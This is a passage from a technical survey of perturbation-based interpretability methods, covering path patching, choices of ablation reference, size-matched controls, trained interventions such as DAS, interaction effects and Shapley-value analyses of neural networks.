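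Path patching can also test several routes at once. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give each path through the network its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running sum, the output becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The investigator feeds the original input to the paths that a hypothesis includes and another input to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

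Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan". In the standard explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head finds the mark that matches the current token and copies the token at that position. They tested what this implies for the later heads' values, queries and keys in a two-layer model without MLP layers. On a scale where 0% is no better than treating the later heads as irrelevant, the three claims scored about 64%, 49% and 53% separately, but only 28% when tested together.

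Adding routes in which first-layer heads attend to a token's own position raised the joint score to 49%. The standard explanation therefore left out routes that the model uses. The shortfalls of the separate tests add up to more than 100 points, while the joint test fell short by 72, so testing claims one at a time wouldn't have predicted the joint result. (The scale uses absolute changes in the model's prediction error, which need not add up even in a linear model.)

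### What the biological algebra still offers

Modular response analysis could recover direct strengths in a network without holding anything fixed. In the linear example, increasing a by 1 increases b by 4 and y by 7, while increasing b by 1 increases y by 1. So 4 of the 7 must come through b, which leaves a direct strength of 3. But differentiating y with respect to a, with b held fixed, gives the same number more directly, so there is little reason to use modular response analysis when gradients are available.

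The algebra could be more useful when an investigator can record intermediate values but not overwrite them. For example, somebody else might operate a system in which several models pass messages to one another, and keep a log of those messages. An investigator who can read the log but alter only the inputs could still calculate each message's direct influence on the result. This would require a meaningful number to represent each message, enough independent perturbations, and inputs that affect the result only through the messages. An investigator who sees only the final answer can't use the method.

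Literature searches have turned up no published use of modular response analysis on a trained neural network. The closest work found is *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses a related idea from biology. Biologists identify gene modules by finding genes whose activity rises and falls together as conditions change. The paper similarly groups parts of a language model by their susceptibilities, which measure how each part responds to slight shifts in the training data. Similar responses suggest a shared function, but they don't show whether one part directly influences another or both respond to a common cause.

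### When contributions sum to the output

The control coefficients of metabolic control analysis add to one because of proportional scaling. Trained networks generally don't scale in this way, but one simple kind does. A *ReLU* unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If a network consists only of weighted sums and ReLU units, with no added constants (*biases*), doubling the input doubles every value in the network. In general, f(kx) = k f(x) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k to 1 gives

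Σ_i x_i (∂f/∂x_i) = f(x)

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) states this result for bias-free ReLU networks. Dividing both sides by f(x) gives scaled sensitivities that add to one, as in the summation theorem. Like the sigma-factor coefficients in the previous section, they can be negative or greater than one, so they can't always be read as shares.

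For f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 7, and input times gradient gives scores of 6 and 1. Adding a bias of −4 inside the ReLU lowers the output to 3 but leaves the gradients at 2 and 1, so the scores still add up to 7. Srinivas and Fleuret make the sum match the output again by including the bias times its own gradient, which is −4 here. They observe that constants introduced by normalization layers are often much larger than the explicit biases, so this correction can be large in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the corrected sum equals the whole output, including what the biases produce when the input is zero. The sum therefore does not measure how much the output changes from a reference input.

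Scores that account for the output can be a poor guide to sensitivity. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function that is 3x₁ + x₂ when both inputs are above 1, and x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at or below 1. Integrated gradients from zero gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking changes, although the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points. They prove that, in general, no set of scores for the inputs alone can both account for the output and depend only on the local linear formula.

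Several operations in a transformer prevent its output from scaling in proportion to its input. If multiplying the input by any positive factor c multiplies the output by c^k, then the products of each input component and its gradient sum to k times the output.

| Operation | Effect of doubling its input | Sum of input times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without bias | Output doubles | The output |
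| RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its typical size | Output hardly changes | Close to zero |
| SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | No fixed factor | No fixed multiple |
| Attention | Attention weights change as well as values | No fixed multiple |
| Product of two linear layers | Output quadruples | Twice the output |

Models with RMSNorm apply it just before computing the logits. Doubling the final residual stream therefore leaves the logits almost unchanged, and the stream's input-times-gradient scores sum to nearly zero whatever the logits are.

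*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RelP to make the attribution scores sum to the output. When calculating gradients, RelP treats the attention weights, the RMSNorm divisor and the nonlinear factor in SiLU as constants. It also halves the gradient in the MLP layers, because in the models studied these layers multiply two linear functions of the same input. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas the paper's version of integrated gradients needs ten.

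Arora and colleagues used these scores to choose MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. About 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form when the researchers set the others to their average values. On a benchmark for selecting whole heads and MLP layers, however, restoring the sum didn't improve the average error, which was 0.08, the same as for an ordinary gradient-based estimate of patching.

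Freezing the attention weights leaves out any influence that works by changing where a later head attends. In GPT-2 small, the four heads that redirect the name movers act in this way. The attribution scores could still add up exactly to the total even if those four heads' scores included none of this influence.

### Groups of hidden units

Often many hidden units act together, and scoring each one separately doesn't show which ones form a group. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CODEC for finding such groups. The paper applies it to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. The network's hidden units form *channels*, each of which responds to the same pattern at every location in the image.

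CODEC uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel contributes to the highest logit, and adds up each channel's contributions over all locations. Repeating this for 50,000 images gives a table of channels by images. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a few active parts, then finds groups of channels, called modes, that tend to contribute together.

To test the modes, Melander and colleagues found those that best matched each image category and removed their most heavily weighted channels. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that category and left the others largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognize black widows and little else. Across the categories, these modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes computed from activations, which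 record how strongly a channel responds but not how that response affects the output.

The contribution modes also matched the categories more closely, but this is partly due to how the comparison is set up. The highest logit usually belongs to the correct category, so a gradient taken from it already carries information about the category, whereas an activation has no such link to the output. The removal tests are better evidence because they change the network and measure the effect. But they don't separate direct from indirect influence, since each contribution covers every route from the channel to the output.

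Removal worked less well in ViT-B, an image transformer, though the contribution modes still did better than activation modes. Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a model of the retina, a three-layer network trained to predict the firing of real cells in response to natural scenes. Earlier work had found that its hidden units closely match recordings from retinal cells that were not used to fit it. CODEC identified groups of units that drive different output cells at different times, and combinations of groups that change which visual pattern a cell responds to. Holding many cells fixed at once would be very hard in living tissue, so researchers can use a model like this to choose which groups to test. Experiments on the retina are still needed to determine whether it uses the same groups.

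### A ranking from control theory

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, takes a different approach, borrowed from the engineering of control systems. For a given input, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation. A table B gives the response of each hidden neuron to a small change in the input, and a table C gives the direct response of the output to each hidden neuron. Moon calls these properties controllability and observability, and combines them in the matrix

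M = B Bᵀ Cᵀ C

Each eigenvector of M is a pattern of activity across the hidden neurons. Neurons score highly if they have large entries in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The score is meant to find neurons that both respond strongly to the input and strongly affect the output.

Moon tries this on two small networks, with four and six hidden neurons, but does not check the rankings with ablation. In the larger network, the leading score falls from 0.198 to 0.060 when the input is changed to one that nearly switches off many neurons, as we would expect when small changes no longer pass through them.

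The ranking doesn't work as Moon intends in the smaller network, which has one input and one output. With a single input, the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is B rescaled to length one. C affects the overall size of the scores but not their order, so the method ranks neurons only by how strongly they respond to the input. Moon's numbers allow a comparison with the chain rule. Multiplying a neuron's response to the input by the output's total response to that neuron gives the part of the input's effect that passes through it.

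| Neuron | Response to the input | Moon's importance score | Part of the input's effect passing through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, neuron 1 | 0.740 | 0.191 | 0.20 |
| First layer, neuron 2 | −0.238 | 0.020 | 0.09 |
| Second layer, neuron 1 | 0.464 | 0.075 | 0.32 |
| Second layer, neuron 2 | 0.073 | 0.002 | −0.03 |

In each layer the last column adds up to 0.29, the full effect on the output per unit of change in the input. By Moon's score, neuron 1 of the first layer is nearly ten times as important as its neighbour, but it carries only a little over twice as much of the effect. The neuron that carries the most is in the second layer, and its score is less than half that of the top-ranked neuron.

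## Choosing the perturbation and the reference state

Holding other influences fixed determines which routes a response includes, but the response also depends on the value that replaces the perturbed influence. In the earlier example of y = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero lowers y by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b ranks first. But if a averages 0 over the dataset and b averages 4.9, replacing each by its average lowers y by 3 and 0.1, so a ranks first. Both rankings are correct, since replacing by zero measures the effect of an influence's whole value, while replacing by the average measures only the effect of its difference from that average.

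### The question each replacement answers

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an internal value into its average and the present input's deviation from that average:

u(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ. For b, the two terms are 4.9 and 0.1. Resample ablation uses the value from another, randomly chosen input, while activation patching uses the value from an input chosen to differ in one respect.

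| Replacement | Question | Fall in y for a | Fall in y for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the whole value supply? | 3 | 5 |
| Average over the dataset | What does this input's deviation from the average supply? | 3 | 0.1 |
| Value from a random input | What happens if the value belongs to the wrong input? | 3 on average | 0.1 on average |
| Value from a matched input with a = 1, b = 4 | What does the difference between these two inputs supply? | 0 | 1 |

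Mean and resample ablation agree here only because the model is linear. If y = u² and u is +1 and −1 equally often, mean ablation sets u to its average of 0, a value u never takes, and lowers y from 1 to 0. Resampling always leaves y at 1, because y doesn't depend on the sign of u.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is also an arbitrary value. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it anyway, partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished the groups of heads being compared. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the head when the head is removed completely. That is a legitimate thing to test, but a sharper contrast between heads doesn't make zero the better reference, since the contrast may come from the disruption that zeroing causes.

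The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under each method in seven families of language models. In five of them, the average internal values are close to zero, and the losses under the two methods correlate at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation is 0.541.

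*Beyond Importance* (2026) finds that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranks first for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping activations between inputs. It describes mean ablation as gentler than zero ablation, so the two seem to differ more in strength than in kind. Agreement at the top of a ranking doesn't guarantee agreement further down. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the same model's heads by single ablations to find those that act as backups for others. The ranking scores 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

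### Removing information without adding any

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of a replacement. A replacement deletes information about the current input, and it may insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, it could make a model treat a prompt about the Colosseum as one about the Louvre. It could also contradict the rest of the prompt in a way that never occurred in training.

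To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(model with u set to a, unmodified model)]

L measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, and E averages over inputs from the task. All replacements that don't depend on the current input delete the same information. If one of them does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing. A random replacement cannot do less expected damage than a*, because its expected damage is an average of the damage done by constant replacements.

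They tested this on GPT-2 small with a task Wang and colleagues had studied, choosing between two names. For the median component, a* did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, at least two thirds of the damage from the usual ablations was spoofing. The importance ranking from a* was also closest to the one from matched inputs, with a correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Matched inputs are an imperfect standard, though, because their values still depend on the present input and may preserve some useful information.

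The method needs a set of inputs because, for a single input, the least damaging constant is the value u already has, which gives every component an importance of zero. The method can therefore show how much a task depends on a component, but it can't attribute a single output.

### States that the model never produces

Taking replacements from real inputs does not keep a model within its normal range, because each value may be normal while the combination is not. Suppose that two internal values are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and that the output metric is

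m = u₁ + 5 × max(0, u₁ − u₂)

In the undisturbed model the second term is always zero, so moving from one normal state to the other changes m by 1. Patching only u₁, from 0 to 1, creates the unnatural state (1, 0) and changes m by 6. Five sixths of this change comes from the second term. If the output metric were just u₁, patching would create the same unnatural state but would correctly give a change of 1.

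*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push internal values away from their natural distribution. It classifies these shifts as harmless or pernicious depending on how the rest of the network reacts, and an intervention that is harmless for one claim can be pernicious for another. As the example shows, the distance from normal states can't distinguish the two cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. A detector of pernicious cases therefore can't be tested against labelled examples.

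### Damage from the size of a change

Some parts of a network may be sensitive to any disturbance, whatever information it removes. There is a hint of this in the grammar study with the GPT-2 comparison, where mean-ablating the units selected as most relevant to grammar lowered performance by 7.9% on average, but mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.8%.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses a stricter control. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence and update a memory at each step. Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ adds the change x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control shuffles the channels of this change before adding it, so the change has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.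 If the block's content matters, the real ablation should do more damage than the control.

In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount. The 90% interval for the average difference across the twelve blocks was −0.044 to +0.016 points. Ablating the block that a standard analysis would call most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but its shuffled control lowered it by 1.29 points. This block also received the largest change relative to the residual stream.

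The same test did detect content in two image transformers without Mamba blocks. The real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than its control in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. But single ablations also did much more damage on average in those models (2.10 and 1.66 points) than in MambaVision (0.34), which leaves more room for a difference. As a fraction of the damage, the content-specific part was similar in the small MambaVision model (0.20) and Swin-T (0.24), but much larger in DeiT-Small (0.91).

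MambaVision's attention blocks do compute something useful, although ablating them one at a time hardly shows it. Ablating all six together caused a drop of 20.6 points, while shuffled changes to all six, with one shuffle per stage to keep them aligned, caused a drop of 7.8.

Shuffling also has a weakness, because it can move a large value into a channel whose values are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. The study therefore includes a second control that flips the signs of randomly chosen channels and keeps every magnitude in place. In MambaVision, this control led to the same conclusion.

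Perturbation size is also a problem with resampling. The difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one value's deviation from the mean, so replacing a value with a resampled one typically changes the stream about 1.4 times as much as replacing it with the mean. In the small MambaVision model, resampling lowered accuracy significantly more than mean ablation did for seven of the twelve blocks, and less for none. The choice is between resampling's realistic values and mean ablation's smaller disturbance.

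### Perturbations that reach more than their target

Biologists using modular response analysis need perturbations that don't act directly on the output. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with optogenetics, in which they make neurons sensitive to light and stimulate them with flashes. A flash usually reaches many neurons at once. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) simulated three neurons, A, B and C, where light stimulates A and B but only B drives C. Because A and B tend to fire together, the usual estimates from correlation or regression wrongly attribute some of C's activity to A.

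Their remedy is an *instrumental variable*, an idea from economics. An instrument changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Here the instrument is the short period after firing, typically 1 to 4 milliseconds, when a neuron is much less able to fire again. (In the first part of this period it can't fire at all.) If A happens to have fired just before a flash, the flash has no effect on A but still stimulates B. This gives an estimate of A's influence on C:

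(C's response rate when A is ready − C's response rate when A has just fired) / (A's response rate when ready − A's response rate when it has just fired)

If C responds equally often in both cases, the estimate is zero and A is not the cause. Suppose B responds to 50% of flashes when ready and to none when it has just fired, while C responds to 30% in the first case and 10% in the second. The estimate for B is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This is a total response because it includes any influence that passes through other neurons.

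Slow changes in network activity can still affect both A's recent firing and C's readiness to fire. Lepperød and colleagues reduce this bias by subtracting from each response rate the rate measured 2 milliseconds earlier. In their simulation, the combined method correctly found an influence from B and almost none from A, but it needed about a million flashes to converge and worked best with sparse connections and few stimulated neurons. They tested it only on simulated networks because they knew of no clean recordings from networks whose connections are known.

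Overwriting one internal value in a trained network directly changes only that value, but editing a prompt can change several things. Deleting a document, for instance, also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of every later word. An investigator with access to the model's internals can check for such side effects by making the edit, restoring the internal value it was meant to change, and rerunning the rest of the model. If the output metric still differs from its original value, part of the edit's effect did not pass through that internal value.

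### Interventions trained to have a large effect

Some methods use training to choose the perturbation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a direction in a model's internal state that carries a concept, such as whether a movie review is positive. It runs the model on two contrasting inputs and copies only the state's component along that direction from the second run into the first. Training adjusts the direction until the first run's output matches the second input's answer. Researchers often take a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept.

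*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares this with copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the gradient of the output metric. For small changes, copying the whole state has an effect of w·Δ, and copying only the part along a unit vector d has an effect of (w·d)(d·Δ). The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole if other parts have effects of the opposite sign.

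In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and copying only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. Copying along the halfway direction moves the state by (0.854, 0.354). The excess comes from the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the new halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

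Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often this happens on 90 tasks and fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. T is the total effect of replacing the entire input. Copying the whole of the last state before the logits gives exactly T. The usual training loss for DAS rewards making the second input's answer more probable. With this loss, the effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that it rewarded an effect of exactly T, the median effect was within 3.0% of T.

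The second result shows that the excess comes mainly from the training objective. It is not an independent measurement of the model, because a direction trained to reach T will naturally come close to it.

Earlier in the network, copying the state at one position usually produces only part of T. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

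The choice of comparison can change how we interpret a result. In one example, the input to Qwen2.5-0.5B is a review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished", and the contrasting review is negative.

| Location | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 T | 0.53 T | 0.44 T |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 T | 0.86 T | 0.09 T |
| Last state before the logits | 1 T | 2.98 T | 2.98 T |

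Judged by DAS alone, "cherished" at layer 10 matters more than "sweet" at layer 8. Copying whole states reverses this order. (The whole-state figures for both words include copying one other part of the sentence if that increases the effect.) The learned direction at "cherished" works mostly by changing how much later positions attend to the word, and copying the whole state hardly changes this.

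Whole-state copying therefore still shows where the model carries the information, and its effects depend much less on changed attention. Across all mapped locations, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of its summed effect but removed 58% of the excess from DAS. But it is an imperfect standard, because copying the state at only some positions can create an unnatural mixture, which gave about 120% of T at two layers of Pythia-410m. The comparison also measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether a direction represents the concept correctly. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect that appears only with a learned direction is an illusion or a sign of latent structure in the model.

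This also affects published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores such methods by the size of their effects, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Benchmarks that count correct answers can miss the excess, because a method that already gets every example right can't score any higher.

In earlier work on images, Fong and colleagues warn that searching freely for perturbations with a large effect usually finds adversarial ones, which exploit quirks of the network. So they restrict the search to smooth masks that cover a fixed share of the image. Even so, keeping about 15% of a picture of a porcupine and blurring the rest produced a higher score for "porcupine" than the intact picture did.

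Optimal ablation does the opposite and searches for the replacement that harms the model's performance least. Both results are extremes over many possible perturbations and should be reported as such.

### What a study needs to report

A reader can interpret a perturbation result only if the study reports the following:

- **The reference value and the data behind it.** When the MambaVision researchers switched to larger images, averages from the new size revealed a content effect of 0.23 points. Reusing the old averages would have hidden it. Repeating the main result with a second reference shows whether the ranking depends on the choice. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that it can change which parts of a model a search identifies as responsible for a task.
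- **The size of the change, with a size-matched control.** One random control is not enough. For one block of Swin-T, a single shuffle suggested a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32.
- **What else the perturbation changed,** and for a prompt edit, how much of the response remains after restoring the intended target.
- **How the researchers chose the perturbation.** If they trained or searched for it, the study should give the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, with its uncertainty. Testing on new examples is no substitute. On held-out templates for the two-name task, DAS still exceeded T in all 13 models tested.
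- **More than one output metric.** Ablating the last attention block of the small MambaVision model did more damage than the shuffled control by accuracy, but less by the probability of the correct class.

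## Redundant and interacting influences

Even with a well-chosen reference state, removing influences one at a time can give the wrong total effect if one influence can replace another, or if two influences work only together. Suppose two influences have values a = b = 1, and removing one sets it to zero. If y = max(a, b), removing either influence leaves y at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. If y = ab, removing either lowers y to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect. Adding up the effects of the single removals would credit the two influences with 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although removing both lowers y by 1 in each case.

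Write f(11) for the output with both influences present, f(10) with only a, f(01) with only b and f(00) with neither. The *pairwise interaction*, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects, is then

f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for max(a, b) and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for ab. A negative value means that the influences are at least partly substitutes, and a positive value means that each has a larger effect when the other is present. The size also depends on the reference state. For y = ab, the interaction falls from 1 to 0.25 if removal sets an influence to 0.5 instead of zero.

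MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. In one of their examples, a classifier detects whether a sentence is in French. Replacing any one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly changes the result, but replacing all of them does. They suggest ablating a group of components together and comparing the effect with the sum of the separate effects, which takes little compute. A difference shows that the components interact, but agreement is weaker evidence that they don't, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

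This check measures damage instead of output, which reverses the sign. Removing substitutes together does more damage than the separate removals add up to (1 against 0 for the maximum), while removing influences that need each other does less (1 against 2 for the product). Recent papers have interpreted both patterns as redundancy. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single unit of a language model barely changed its predictions (by less than 0.001 nats), but ablating a whole block did more damage than the sum of its parts, which is the pattern of substitutes. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a model trained on single-cell data. Ablating two features of the same biological pathway together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating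 three had 0.59 times. The paper concludes that the features are redundant copies and that the model doesn't require several signals at once. But a ratio below one only means that the damage from the removals overlaps. It doesn't show that one feature can replace another, since y = ab requires both inputs and has a ratio of 0.5.

Perturbing inputs in pairs may also miss redundant influences. If y = max(a, b, c) and the inputs are three copies of the same value, 1, removing any two leaves y at 1. *Influence decompositions for neural network attribution* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2021) therefore classifies influences by how many inputs an investigator has to perturb together to change a classifier's decision.

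### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game, gives each influence a single score that takes the combinations into account. Start with no influences present and add them one at a time in some order. Each influence receives the change in output when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all n! possible orders:

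φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [f(influences before i, and i) − f(influences before i)]

For max(a, b), a adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. For the product ab, a adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Its average contribution is one half in both cases.

| | max(a, b) | ab | (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing a alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
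| Gain from adding a when b is absent | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of a, and of b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two influences, a and b, the Shapley value of a equals f(10) − f(00) plus half the interaction. Because the interaction is split equally between a and b, the shares alone don't show whether there was an interaction or what sign it had. This matters when deciding whether to remove a, because the loss could be 0, 0.5 or 1.

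*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that make this division fair. The shares add up to the total, influences that contribute equally to every group receive equal shares, an influence that never contributes receives zero, and an influence's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. No other rule meets all four. But a fair share can be a poor guide to importance when many influences duplicate one another. If ten influences can each produce the output alone, each receives a tenth, and a ranking may put all of them below a minor influence that has no substitute. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to the string section of an orchestra, where each player's share is small but the section's combined share can be large.

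Two measurements of a single influence recover the interaction, which the shares leave out. The interaction equals the loss from removing a when b is present minus the gain from adding a when b is absent. Noising and denoising, the two directions of activation patching, measure the loss and the gain respectively, so running both distinguishes the first two columns of the table. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs examples of the case in the first column, in which patching any one carrier of the information is sufficient but ablating carriers one at a time shows that none is necessary. With more than two influences, the same difference gives the interaction between a and all the others taken as one block.

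### Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis

Neuroscientists developed *multi-perturbation Shapley analysis* to infer the function of brain areas from combinations of lesions. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, for example, treats 150 areas, plus the rest of the brain, as players in a game whose outcome is the patient's performance. An investigator can damage any combination of parts in a trained network, but must study patients with the lesions they already have.

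The main obstacle is the number of combinations. With 256 parts there are about 10⁷⁷ subsets, too many to test, so the analysis removes the parts one at a time in randomly chosen orders. It credits each part with the change its removal causes. Averaging these changes over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values.

Dixit and colleagues applied this to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight *experts*, alternative subnetworks, and the model uses two of them for each token. The researchers sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which meant testing up to 256,000 damaged versions of the model on nine tasks in arithmetic, language identification and factual knowledge. This took just under nine days on a single A100 graphics processor, even with the model's parameters compressed to 4 bits.

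One expert in an early layer had a far higher value than any other. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues then ranked the experts by their values for arithmetic and used the ranking to choose which to remove on a separate set of school mathematics problems, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-ranked expert, and removing the top 40 lowered it to zero. The ranking carried over to new problems, but these results don't show whether the 70 experts were substitutes for one another or did little. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions can't reveal such dependencies, and they leave the analysis of pairs to later work.

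They also found that the spread of functions depends on training. In small networks that recognize handwritten digits, they removed the 40 most important of 200 hidden neurons. Accuracy dropped to chance if training had included a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% without the penalty.

### A network that plays an arcade game

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple removals on a network small enough to understand in detail. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the network to play Space Invaders. It chose among six actions using 12 numbers that summarize two frames of the game, and averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They removed each node and each connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

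Single removals and the Shapley analysis ranked the parts differently. In the single removals, inputs −1 and −9 were the most important nodes, and removing node 0 had almost no effect. Yet removing the loop from node 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other connection, even though removing node 0 also removes that loop. The Shapley analysis ranked node 0 first. It also gave a large negative value to the connection from input −4 to node 0, although removing that connection alone had no effect.

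Recordings of the nodes' activity explained the difference. Node 0 is the command to take no action. Input −4 excites it and the loop inhibits it, so without the loop node 0 wins too often and the player freezes. If the connection from −4 is missing, node 0 stays quiet with or without the loop. In an idealized version, with a score of 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing, the outcomes are:

| Loop on node 0 | Connection from −4 | Score |
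|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Absent | Present | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 1 |
| Absent | Absent | 1 |

The Shapley values are +0.5 for the loop and −0.5 for the connection, and the interaction is +1, all with the same signs as the measured values. The second removal repairs the damage from the first. Neurologists know this from experiments on cats as the Sprague effect.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results. This is a fair criticism of the claim that node 0 is irrelevant, since removing single nodes did not reveal the mechanism. But the intact network does play equally well without node 0. The Shapley value measures something different, because it averages over networks in which, on average, half of the other parts are already missing. The negative value of the connection from −4 describes its effect after the loop has gone, not during normal play.

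To measure interactions, they calculated the Shapley value of two connections treated as one and subtracted the value of each when the other was absent. The loop and the connection from −4 had the strongest positive interaction of all pairs. They used only 100 orders because of the computation required, and they chose the cutoff for a notable interaction arbitrarily, so the list of weaker interactions is less certain.

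### Predicting the effect of random removals

Regression is an alternative to averaging over orders. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR, for component attribution via regression. For a given input, they ablate a random 5% or 10% of a model's components, record the output, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

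output ≈ constant + sum of w_i over the components that remain

The weight w_i is the attribution score of component i. In image classifiers, a component was a convolutional filter or a row of a weight matrix, and ablation set its parameters to zero. The output metric was the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Shah and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict the outputs for new random subsets of components. They also compared these scores with scores from ablating one component at a time and from a gradient estimate of those single ablations.

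| Model | Components | Random ablations | Correlation, COAR | Correlation, single ablations | Correlation, gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

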